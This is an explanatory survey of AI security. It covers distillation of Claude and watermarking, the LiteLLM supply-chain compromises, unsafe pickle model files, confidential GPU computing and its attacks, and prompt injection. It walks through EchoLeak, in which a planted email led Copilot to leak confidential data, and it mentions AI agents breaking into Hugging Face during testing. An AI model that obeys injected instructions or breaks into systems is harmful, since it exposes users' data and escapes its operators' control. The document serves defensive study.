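With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions, tools and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This blocks a common way of exposing the reasoning, but it also affects developers on those accounts who edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning can also no longer read every step to find out why Claude made a mistake.

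The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. This could spoil the copiers' training data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies test the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

Account controls can't protect conversations that somebody has already saved. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that people used to access Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the original accounts can be legitimate, which makes this route hard to block.

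### Proving that a model is a copy

Watermarks don't prevent copying, but they can help to prove it. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each new token, in a way that depends on the preceding text. The model slightly favours tokens from one half, called the green half. Ordinary text is about 50% green. A model trained on watermarked replies may pick up part of the preference, and the developer can then test that model's output. If a share p of n tokens is green, the result is

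s = 2√n (p − 0.5)

standard deviations above chance, treating the tokens as independent. A rival's model that chose green tokens only 51% of the time would reach s = 4 after 40,000 tokens, which would happen by luck about once in 30,000 tests.

The watermark slightly restricts the model's word choice for every user. It is weaker in code, because often only one token is correct. A copier can also have another model paraphrase the replies before training on them. Even a clear result shows only that watermarked text was in the training data. The rival might have used fake accounts, bought transcripts, or collected web pages where customers had posted Claude's answers. Anthropic's attributions in February came from traffic records, which do show who was asking.

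A fingerprint is a rare question with an unusual answer that the developer trains into the model, like a harmless backdoor. Ordinary users almost never ask the question, so the fingerprint has almost no effect on them. It works well for identifying stolen weights, because they still produce the unusual answer. It is much less useful against distillation, because the copy learns the answer only if the copier happens to ask the question.

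### Theft, breach of terms or normal practice

Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but objects to covert, large-scale copying without permission. The dispute is therefore about how the labs got access and what they were allowed to do with the replies.

Breach of terms is the easiest charge to support. If the accounts were what Anthropic describes, they broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. Paying with stolen cards is fraud, whether or not distillation is wrong. But Anthropic mostly attributes the stolen cards and keys to the resellers, and a lab could claim that it had simply bought a service. MiniMax would find that harder to claim, because it allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. A lab that buys old transcripts may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

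"Theft" is harder to establish. Anthropic still has its model, and US copyright law protects the work of human authors, so it is difficult to claim ownership of a chatbot's answers. Anthropic probably has a better claim that the hidden reasoning is a trade secret, because it encrypts that reasoning and the labs had to get around the encryption.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, which weakens the companies' moral complaint more than their contractual one. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse them of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so the case is not equivalent to using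 thousands of fake accounts, but it shows that Chinese labs are not the only ones that train on a competitor's outputs.

Anthropic also objects to distillation on safety grounds. A distilled model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic says its experiments showed that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. This is a reason for governments to care about distillation even if no court would call it theft. The Chinese government rejects the accusations and, according to Tom's Hardware, has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI.

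By late November, the US government's response to distillation consisted mostly of warnings and proposals. In a student opinion article on 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to put the labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Eight days later the Commerce Department blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary, but in a case about access to Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. It went to the House science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

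## The system layer: compromised software packages and model files

LiteLLM is an obvious target for anyone seeking API keys to steal, such as those that resellers use to reach Claude. This open-source program gives developers a single way to call more than 100 AI services. Many companies run it as a gateway, a server that passes on their AI requests and stores the key for each provider. In March 2026, criminals published two releases of LiteLLM, under its usual name and through its usual source, that contained code for stealing passwords and keys.

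### How LiteLLM lost its publishing token

Python programmers share code as packages through a public registry called PyPI and download them with an installer such as pip. To publish a new version, a maintainer needs a token, a secret string that works like a password. LiteLLM's maintainers kept their token in the project's build pipeline, the automated system that tests code changes and publishes releases.

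The theft started in another project, Trivy, a popular open-source tool that scans software for security flaws. In *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, an analysis for the security company JFrog, Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) trace the first break-in to an unsafe setting on GitHub, the site that hosts Trivy's code. The setting gave code proposed by outsiders access to the project's secrets. After disclosing a break-in on 1 March, Trivy's owner, Aqua, replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. Aqua explained that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials (quoted in Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026).

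On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP published a malicious version of the security scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. The pipeline therefore ran the malicious version, which copied the secrets it found there. The AI testing company Giskard (2026) notes that the pipeline gave Trivy access to every secret, including the PyPI token.

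TeamPCP used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI on 24 March. Because it uploaded them directly, the malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code, so customers who reviewed the source would not have found it.

### What the malware collected

Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only when a program loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that runs every time Python starts. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* warns that installing this version was enough to set off the malware, because pip runs on Python.

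Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, cryptocurrency wallets and command history. The malware encrypted what it found so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that share work automatically, the malware also tried to install itself on every server in the group. It left behind a small program that checked about every 50 minutes for something new to download and run, and deleting LiteLLM did not remove that program.

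### How long it lasted and who was affected

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its product, counted 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The download rates are fairly similar, about 1,000 a minute in FutureSearch's count and 780 in PyPI's, so most of the difference in downloads comes from the different exposure times. Because PyPI runs the registry, a company checking its records would be wise to assume the longer period. LiteLLM itself tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

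Downloads overstate the number of victims, because an automated pipeline may install the same package hundreds of times a day. Better evidence came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the archive held 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another security company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset, but stressed that exposure does not prove that anyone broke into them.

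ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that the attack potentially exposed 434,000 pipelines. That figure is so close to the number of files that it may count files instead of pipelines. One pipeline can produce many files, so the number of exposed pipelines could be lower.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, found the malware because it had a bug. A plugin in his code editor installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 without his asking, six minutes after its release. The startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again and launched another, until the laptop crashed. Without this bug, the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer. McMahon used an AI coding assistant to trace the cause of the crash, and his company reported the malware to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026)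 describes how hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion with spam and somebody closed it from the owner's account.

### Flaws in the serving software

An attacker can also exploit a mistake in a genuine release. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting such a mistake in LiteLLM. The gateway let users test a connection to an outside tool before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the user supplied. Anyone with a valid key, even one with few privileges, could therefore run commands on the server. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai ran commands without a key by combining this flaw with one in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses.

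LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had a subtler flaw. It converts objects in a program to text and back, and uses a short marker to recognise its own objects. Until a fix in December 2025, it did not check whether the marker had come from a user, so an attacker could put the marker in ordinary data and have LangChain build an object that revealed passwords. According to The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (2025), an attacker could also manipulate a prompt so that the model's reply contained the marker. The fix allows LangChain to build only the types of object on an approved list.

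### Model files that run code

Many model files have a similar weakness by design. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, has long used it to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python reads them one at a time and keeps the unfinished pieces in a stack. Most instructions add a number or text, but some import functions and others call them.

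These import and call instructions have a legitimate use, because a model contains objects that Python has to construct. But the file specifies which function to call, so an attacker can name the function that runs operating-system commands, supply a command and place both before the real weights. The command runs as the file loads, and the model may then work normally. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example that deletes every file on the machine, and lists several other formats with the same danger, including joblib and dill.

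Safetensors, a file format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, leaves out the executable instructions that pickle files can contain. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. The loader copies them into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling code. A bug in the loader could still create a security risk, and safetensors does not protect against poisoned training data or Python scripts in the same download. Converting a pickle file to safetensors also means loading it first, which can run malicious code, so the conversion has to happen on a machine that holds no sensitive data.

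Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning model files, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created within a year and found 9,544 pickle-based models. One repository can contain several models, so the share of repositories that use pickle may be lower than 95%.

Hugging Face scans uploads for suspicious imports and puts coloured warnings on them. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that its scanner flagged 5,137 of 13,466 files in unsafe formats and missed the other 8,329 (62%), mainly because it looked only for pickle. The missed files could carry an attack, but most were probably harmless. That result is two years old, but *DITTO* describes gaps in pickle scanning itself. A scanner and PyTorch may read the same file differently, so the scanner can miss instructions that PyTorch will run. Pickle also lets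 a file refer to a function by a registered number, which defeats a scanner that searches for dangerous names.

*DITTO* proposes tracking the stack a model file would build, to work out what the file's instructions do together. Restricted loaders are stricter and run only operations from an approved list, but they often refuse to load harmless models. Model hubs can also be attacked, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face while being tested.

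### Pinned versions and hashes

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package. It would have stopped the March attack at two points. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to 0.69.3, as it did afterwards, its pipeline would not have installed the malicious 0.69.4. Pinning also protected LiteLLM's customers, including everyone who used its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with its package versions already fixed.

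FutureSearch checked the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the malicious versions.

| Version rule | Packages | Accepted the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A maximum version above 1.82 | 383 | Yes |
| A maximum version below 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact safe version | 209 | No |

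A lock file goes further and records the hash of every package, including packages that other packages need. The installer then rejects a file that somebody has altered without changing its version number. As with dataset hashes, though, a lock file created during the attack would have recorded the malware as correct. A lock file also protects only the project that uses it. If that project is a library, people who install it may still get the newest LiteLLM.

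Pinning also delays security fixes. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that Check Point found two other flaws in every version before 1.83.9, so a company that stayed on 1.82.6, the last clean version before the attack, would have had both. PyPI therefore suggests a waiting period, such as refusing any release less than three days old, with exceptions for security fixes. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the March attack. Waiting works only if somebody else installs new releases early and notices when one is malicious.

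### Signed packages and signed models

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. PyPI offers Trusted Publishers, which gives a project's build service a token that expires quickly, so there is no permanent token to steal. PyPI can also attach an attestation, a signed record of which build process produced the package. FutureSearch claims Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March attack.

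That claim is probably too strong. TeamPCP would have needed control of the approved build process, which is harder than using a stolen token, but the pipeline also exposed GitHub credentials. LiteLLM would also have had to move its publishing first, because at the time it ran everything on CircleCI, which PyPI does not list as a supported build service. An attestation would have helped only if customers' installers had rejected packages without one.

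LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers and signed Docker images after March, but attackers published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through both on 21 October 2026. In the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the attack to a master key that an employee accidentally published in May. The company noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter an internal system and take a GitHub token with full control of LiteLLM's code. The attacker switched off the protections on the release process and pointed it to a copy of the code under a nearly identical name. LiteLLM's pipeline then built the malware and produced signed files that looked legitimate, as Ankura (2026) notes in a security bulletin. PyPI blocked them after about an hour and three-quarters. Ankura reports no established link to TeamPCP.

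Developers can sign models in the same way by signing the hashes of all the files in a release. A customer can then detect whether somebody has replaced the weights on a hub. Signing models would not have helped in the March attack, which did not involve a model file. It also does not protect against a malicious developer, who can sign a malicious model.

### Inventories of components

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a product, including those brought in by other packages. An AI version also lists models and datasets. An inventory would have shortened the search after the March attack, though it would not have stopped the attack. McMahon had not chosen to install LiteLLM, and TechRadar notes that many platforms contain it without their users' knowledge.

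The inventory needs to cover temporary build machines, which may exist for only a few minutes. A list of what is installed today would miss a malicious package that ran on one of them in March. For this reason, LiteLLM published scripts that search old build records. Records of which keys each machine held would also help, since Hudson Rock could not identify the owners of many of the stolen files.

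### Separated build credentials

Giving each step of a pipeline only the secrets it needs would probably have stopped the attack on LiteLLM. A scanner like Trivy has to read code but doesn't need a publishing token. If Trivy had run in its own environment without that token, TeamPCP would have needed another way to publish. LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline separates its environments this way.

In October, the attacker bypassed the separation by using the organisation owner's token, which allowed changes to the rules. Publishing normally needed approval from an account tied to one device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. Separation therefore also has to apply to the people who administer the pipeline, which may be inconvenient for a project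 with two owners because neither can have full control.

Both attacks were also possible because Aqua, and then LiteLLM, had not replaced all their exposed credentials. Customers whose secrets are in the stolen archive have the same problem, because a stolen cloud key works until they revoke it.

### Isolated loading

A company can install a new package or open an unknown model file on a machine with no passwords and almost no network access. This limits the damage if a scanner misses a malicious pickle in a model file. The malware in the March releases would still have run on such a machine, but there would have been little for it to steal. If the machine could connect only to PyPI, the malware also could not have sent anything to the attackers' address.

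A container, the lightweight kind of isolation that Docker provides, may not be enough. When the March malware found Kubernetes credentials, it used them to try to start new containers with access to each server's whole disk. A working gateway is also harder to isolate than a test machine because it needs the provider keys. The company can still restrict the gateway's connections to the addresses of its AI providers and put a spending limit on each key.

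## The system layer: confidential computing on GPUs

Restricting what a gateway can reach helps little if somebody else owns the server. Many companies rent their accelerators, and the owner of a rented machine can normally read everything in its memory. Encryption protects weights on a disk and prompts on a network, but code and data have to be in plaintext (unencrypted) in a GPU's own memory while it works on them, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

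Confidential computing is meant to keep a machine's owner out of a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave. Intel and AMD first built these into ordinary processors, and Nvidia extended them to GPUs in 2023 with the H100 generation. A model developer might use one to run its model in another company's data centre without handing over a copy of the weights, and a hospital might use one to send patient records to a model without letting the cloud operator read them.

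### From switching on to the first token

A developer who runs a secret model on a rented server can't rely on the GPU alone to protect it. The developer's software runs on the server's main processor (CPU), inside a confidential virtual machine. This is a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key made for that machine. The cloud operator's hypervisor, the program that manages all the virtual machines on a server, never receives the key. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

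The GPU then joins the protected area in five steps. Nvidia has published only part of the design, so Gu and colleagues worked out much of it from patents and from traffic they intercepted on an H100.

1. During secure boot, a small security processor on the GPU checks Nvidia's digital signature on the firmware, the GPU's built-in software, before running it.
2. The GPU then produces an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what firmware it is running. The signing key derives from a secret that Nvidia burned into that particular chip. The CPU signs a similar report on the virtual machine, and a verification service compares both reports with the values for approved software.
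3. If everything matches, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights file and sends it to the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and leaves them in ordinary memory for the GPU to collect. The operator can copy this data but not read it.
5. The GPU decrypts the weights into a protected region of its high-bandwidth memory and starts computing. Replies return over the same encrypted link.

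In the last step, the weights are in plaintext again, and the GPU protects them by blocking access from the rest of the server. An attacker could still open the chip package and probe the connections inside. Nvidia's threat model, the list of attacks a product should withstand, excludes this attack because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The threat model also excludes loss of service, since an operator can always switch the machine off.

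*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, stresses that attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not whether that code is correct. If the developer had put one of the malicious LiteLLM releases on the approved list, a machine that loaded it would have passed attestation. Customers also have to trust Nvidia's firmware largely on Nvidia's word, because most of it is closed-source.

### How much speed it costs

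The clearest independent measurement comes from Anonym, a part of Mozilla. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares the speed of two language models on a rented H100 with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode cut the throughput of the smaller model, Mistral-7B, by 15%, from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239. It cut the throughput of the larger, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by 17.5%, from 994 to 820. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%, respectively. The paper gives the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential figure. Those percentages are roughly how many more GPUs a company would need to serve the same traffic.

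Secure Boot, which checks the server's start-up software, was switched off on the test machine, so the test measured speed on a setup that was not fully secured. Other tests give very different results. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) covers a service that keeps swapping models in and out of an H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, but they work for Confidential.ai and are not clearly independent. Nvidia published its own figures for the B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

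| Test | GPU | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Serving one model at a fixed request rate | 15–17.5% |
| *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | H100 | Swapping models in and out | about 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, with tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, with standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
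| NVIDIA | B300 | Serving one large model | 1–7.5% |

The slowdown varies widely because confidential mode slows communication but hardly affects arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid found that it adds about 12 microseconds to each job the CPU sends to the GPU. In their artificial test, producing one round of tokens took about 181 jobs, and confidential mode made the round take 2.4 times as long. Bundling all the jobs into one submission cut the slowdown to 4%. Training is harder to speed up this way because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Swapping models is also slow because every new set of weights has to cross the encrypted link.

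A developer with good engineers can therefore probably serve a model confidentially with a modest loss of performance. A customer who rents a standard setup should expect to lose more, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPUs that confidential GPUs depend on. The attacker places a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers say they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the operator of a machine already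 has.

The attack works because these CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can't read the text but can recognise when it repeats and sometimes work out a secret key from the pattern. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided this by changing the encryption at every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this protection in the server version to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

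The researchers extracted Intel's attestation key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign a report identifying any machine as a genuine confidential one, even if it had no protection. They also recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

Nvidia's check combines the GPU's report with the CPU's. Once the attackers could forge the CPU's report, they could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking into the GPU itself. They then ran GPU workloads unprotected while passing the check. A customer would have seen a valid certificate and released the weights.

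Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with a software update, so the flaw will remain until customers replace the hardware.

### The vendors' answer, tested on a cloud customer

In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's GPU protection inherits the threat model of the attached CPU. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

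The difficulty for a cloud customer is that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building that houses the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* states openly that its design relies on this company to protect the hardware, though not to run the software honestly. It argues that TEE.fail therefore confirms the decision to exclude physical attacks from the threat model.

That division should keep remote administrators, other tenants, and criminals who have taken over the hypervisor from reading the customer's data. These threats are much more common than a technician with an interposer, and guards and cameras make the technician's job harder. The division gives little protection if the operator decides to spy or a government forces it to help. The operator can open its own servers without breaking in, and $1,000 will not deter it. A developer who wants to protect its weights at the upper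 RAND security levels, where the attacker is a state, can't rely on the enclave alone.

The vendors' answer also wrongly assumes that the attacker needs access to the customer's own server. A report can be forged with a key extracted from a different machine. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use it against a customer of a well-guarded cloud, provided the attacker could divert the customer's work to an unprotected machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explains that this is possible because the attestation report doesn't show which provider has the machine, even though the customer implicitly trusts the cloud provider.

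Customers can narrow this gap by accepting only CPUs on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have begun to do this or to check a machine's location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse the machines they are responsible for. These checks would stop the attacker with a server at home, but they do not protect a customer from the organisation that vouches for the machine.

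Two attacks published in 2026 didn't need physical access, so they fall within what the vendors promise to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes "Fabricked", in which a malicious cloud host misroutes memory traffic while an AMD server starts up. The host could then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time, and AMD issued fixes.

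The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) is harder to recover from. It uses software alone to extract the secret from which Milan, an older AMD server chip, derives its attestation keys. An update can fix the vulnerability but can't replace a secret built into the chip, and anyone who has that secret can sign a false report that the update is installed. Customers who need strong protection therefore have reason to refuse Milan machines altogether.

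### Private AI services for phones

Consumer products already use confidential computing. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages on Meta's servers and is designed to prevent Meta from reading them. The user's phone checks the server's attestation before sending anything.

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported a weakness in how such services connect. An attacker can let the phone verify a genuine server and then divert the connection, so that the phone encrypts its data for a compromised machine. A sound enclave is therefore not enough if the phone can't tell which machine it is talking to. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Private Processing and a commercial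 product called Contrast, and was rated high severity. The finding does not show that anybody read WhatsApp messages this way.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, puts more weight on physical security. An outside party certifies the location so that Apple uses only untampered hardware there, and the servers have sensors to detect intrusion. This covers the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude, although users still have to trust Apple and its certifier. Apple can do this more easily than a chipmaker, which can't control the buildings where its customers install their servers.

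### GPUHammer and one flipped bit

An enclave is mainly meant to keep data secret and stop software from tampering with it. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it would not reveal a weight that changed later. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that one user of a GPU could cause such a change in another user's model.

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed close together. Reading one row repeatedly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers had known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They found only eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they tested.

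One can be enough, because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. For ordinary values,

weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary, and m = 0. Flipping the first bit of e gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A neural network adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and one product with a weight that large can swamp all the others.

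Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers, moving the victim's weights up to 50 times so that each flip hit a different one. In the worst case, one flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.3% to 0.02%. The average for all five models fell from 71.3% to less than 0.1%, about what guessing among a thousand labels would give. Flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

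The attack works only if attacker and victim share a GPU and error correction is off. Confidential mode would have blocked this version because it gives the whole GPU to one customer. The team found no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory, and did not test language models. An owner would quickly notice a model that had become useless. A flip that caused a small, specific error would be harder to spot, but the team did not attempt one.

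Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data so that the GPU can find and restore a bit that has changed. On the A6000, it used 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3–10%. That overhead was reasonable because error correction stopped all eight flips, and Nvidia recommended switching it on.

A year later, error correction was no longer enough to protect the same card. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a more intense access pattern on four related Nvidia cards. With error correction off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with about 16 in the first study. Error correction can repair one flip in a block. It can detect two but not repair them, and with three it may change the data to a wrong value without raising an error.

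With error correction on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud machines found, the card is unavailable nearly a quarter of the time. The team also used uncorrected bit flips to take full control of the host computer. That attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

The same team found no bit flips on the cards with high-bandwidth memory that they tested, so the results don't show that an H100 or B200 is vulnerable. Owners of the affected workstation cards should still avoid sharing them between customers who don't trust each other. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Stronger error-correcting codes would repair more flips, but they would use more memory and slow the card further.

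## The application layer: prompt injection in assistants and agents

Even on a secure server, an assistant reads text written by outsiders. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and other office programs. An outsider could have made Copilot disclose confidential company data by sending an employee one email. Aim built a working demonstration. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

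### How an email could leak company data

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's emails and files and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. That search can return an email from a stranger, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that uses such an email to steal confidential text. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions that look like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asks Copilot about internal matters, Copilot can retrieve the email together with confidential documents, follow the instructions and write confidential text into a web address in its reply. The employee's program then automatically loads that address as an image, which sends the text to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

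Three protections failed. A classifier that looks for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a message to a person. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's replies recognised one way of writing a link but not another. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch other web pages on request. These defences had little in common, so no single flaw defeated all three, and Aim's researchers found a separate one in each.

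Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Stripping the links and images blocks this particular route, while keeping outside messages away blocks many routes at once but makes the assistant somewhat less useful.

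*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar email attack on Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click a link. Willison (2025) had seen the same pattern in a dozen products. He attributes it to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

### One stream of text

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the root cause of prompt injection in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director named only as David C, compares it with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never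 runs the data as a command.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one text, with no enforced separation between them. A developer can put labels around the email and train the model to ignore commands inside them. This makes the model less likely to obey those commands but does not guarantee that it won't. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

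He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, as the email's sender did with Copilot. If developers can't rule out such tricks, they have to limit what the model can do.

### CaMeL separates planning from reading

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed this idea into CaMeL in 2025. CaMeL has three parts:

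- A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- A reading model extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against rules before each use of a tool.

Suppose a user writes: "Send the budget to the client. Her address is in this morning's meeting notes." In simplified form, the planning model might write:

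```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is the client's email address?", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

It writes all four lines of the program before the system opens the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes might add a request for the assistant to forward the payroll file as well. The request may fool the reading model, but that model can only return a value for `address`, and no line of the program opens the payroll file.

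The attacker could instead replace the client's address with their own. The program then runs as planned until the last line, where a rule might forbid sending a file to anyone without permission to read it. The interpreter has a record that the address came from the notes, finds that its owner lacks permission to read the budget, and can block the email or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

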